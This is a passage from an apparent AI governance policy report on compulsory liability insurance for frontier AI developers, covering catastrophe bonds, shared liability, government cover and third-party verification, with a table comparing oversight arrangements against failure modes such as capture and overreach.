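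Insurers also rely on having many separate risks. An insurer of 10,000 houses, each with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a $500,000 fire, expects to pay $5 million a year and will usually pay close to that. An insurer that covers five developers for $1 billion each, at the same odds, also expects to pay $5 million a year, but it will pay nothing in about 199 years out of 200 and at least $1 billion in the other. If one flaw affects all five developers at once, it could owe $5 billion. Most of the premium would pay for holding enough capital to cover such losses, and the insurer would have no claims to show it which developers are careful.

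Several proposals try to extend the cover:

- **Catastrophe bonds.** Investors put money into a separate legal entity and the developer pays them regular interest. If a defined catastrophe happens, the money covers the losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that a government could make such bonds a condition of a developer's licence. Investors would still need someone to estimate the risk, and lawyers would fight over whether an event met the definition.
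- **Shared liability.** Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes making developers partly responsible for one another's catastrophes, so that they would insure one another and watch one another's safety. American nuclear operators do something like this. Each reactor has $500 million of private cover, and after a worse accident all operators contribute to a pool that brings the total to about $16 billion.
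- **Government cover.** Trout (2024) proposes that the state cover disasters too large for insurers and charge each developer a compulsory fee according to its risk. This would let officials reward precautions directly. The state could not pay for an existential disaster either, as Trout acknowledges, and officials would have to judge the risk, which is the task that insurers were supposed to take over.

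Insurers would still need verifiers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers cannot see which models their clients run or whether the controls those clients describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to check clients' controls. For example, the insurer Travelers relied on a client's signed statement that it protected its servers with a second login step. The statement was wrong, and in 2022, after the client suffered a ransomware attack, Travelers went to court to cancel the policy.

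An AI insurer would probably hire a verifier or ask for a certificate. If it hires the verifier itself, the verifier answers to someone who loses money when a model fails, which improves on the Illinois arrangement. If it accepts any certificate the developer brings, the conflict of interest remains. If cover were compulsory, a developer that every insurer refused could not lawfully operate. Insurers would then be de facto regulators, and they might refuse cover only because they were short of capital.

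Compulsory insurance looks workable for frequent, moderate harms such as leaked data, and insurers would learn from the claims. For catastrophes, it can ensure that some money is available for victims, but it cannot replace a verifier that examines the developer and that the state can check.

### How the arrangements compare

The table shows how far each arrangement would probably help against five failures in frontier AI. "Inflation" means certificates that tell readers less over time, and "overreach" means demands that are arbitrary, too strict or beyond the verifier's authority. The entries are estimates because most of the evidence comes from other industries. The estimates in the last column are the weakest, because most reformers have worried about leniency rather than overreach.

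| Arrangement | Capture | Shopping | Inflation | Incompetence | Overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public assignment from a common fund | Strong | Strong | Some | Little, unless pay rewards accuracy | Little |
| Government backchecks | Strong for repeatable tests | Some | Strong for repeatable tests | Strong for repeatable tests | Some |
| Inspection on the PCAOB model | Some, while the supervisor stays independent | Some | Some | Strong | Little |
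| Rotation and waiting periods | Some | Little | Little | May worsen it | Little |
| Published reports and complaints | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Revocation after a failure | Some | Little | Some | Some | May worsen it |
| Licences for individuals | Some | Little | Little | Some | Little |
| Industry body under public supervision | Little | Strong, if there is only one | Some | Some | Depends on the supervisor's power to overrule it |
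| Direct public testing | Strong against developers' money, weak against political pressure | Strong | Some | Depends on pay and staff | May worsen it without published rules and appeals |
| Compulsory insurance | Some, up to the policy limit | Some | Some | Some for common harms, little for catastrophes | May worsen it |
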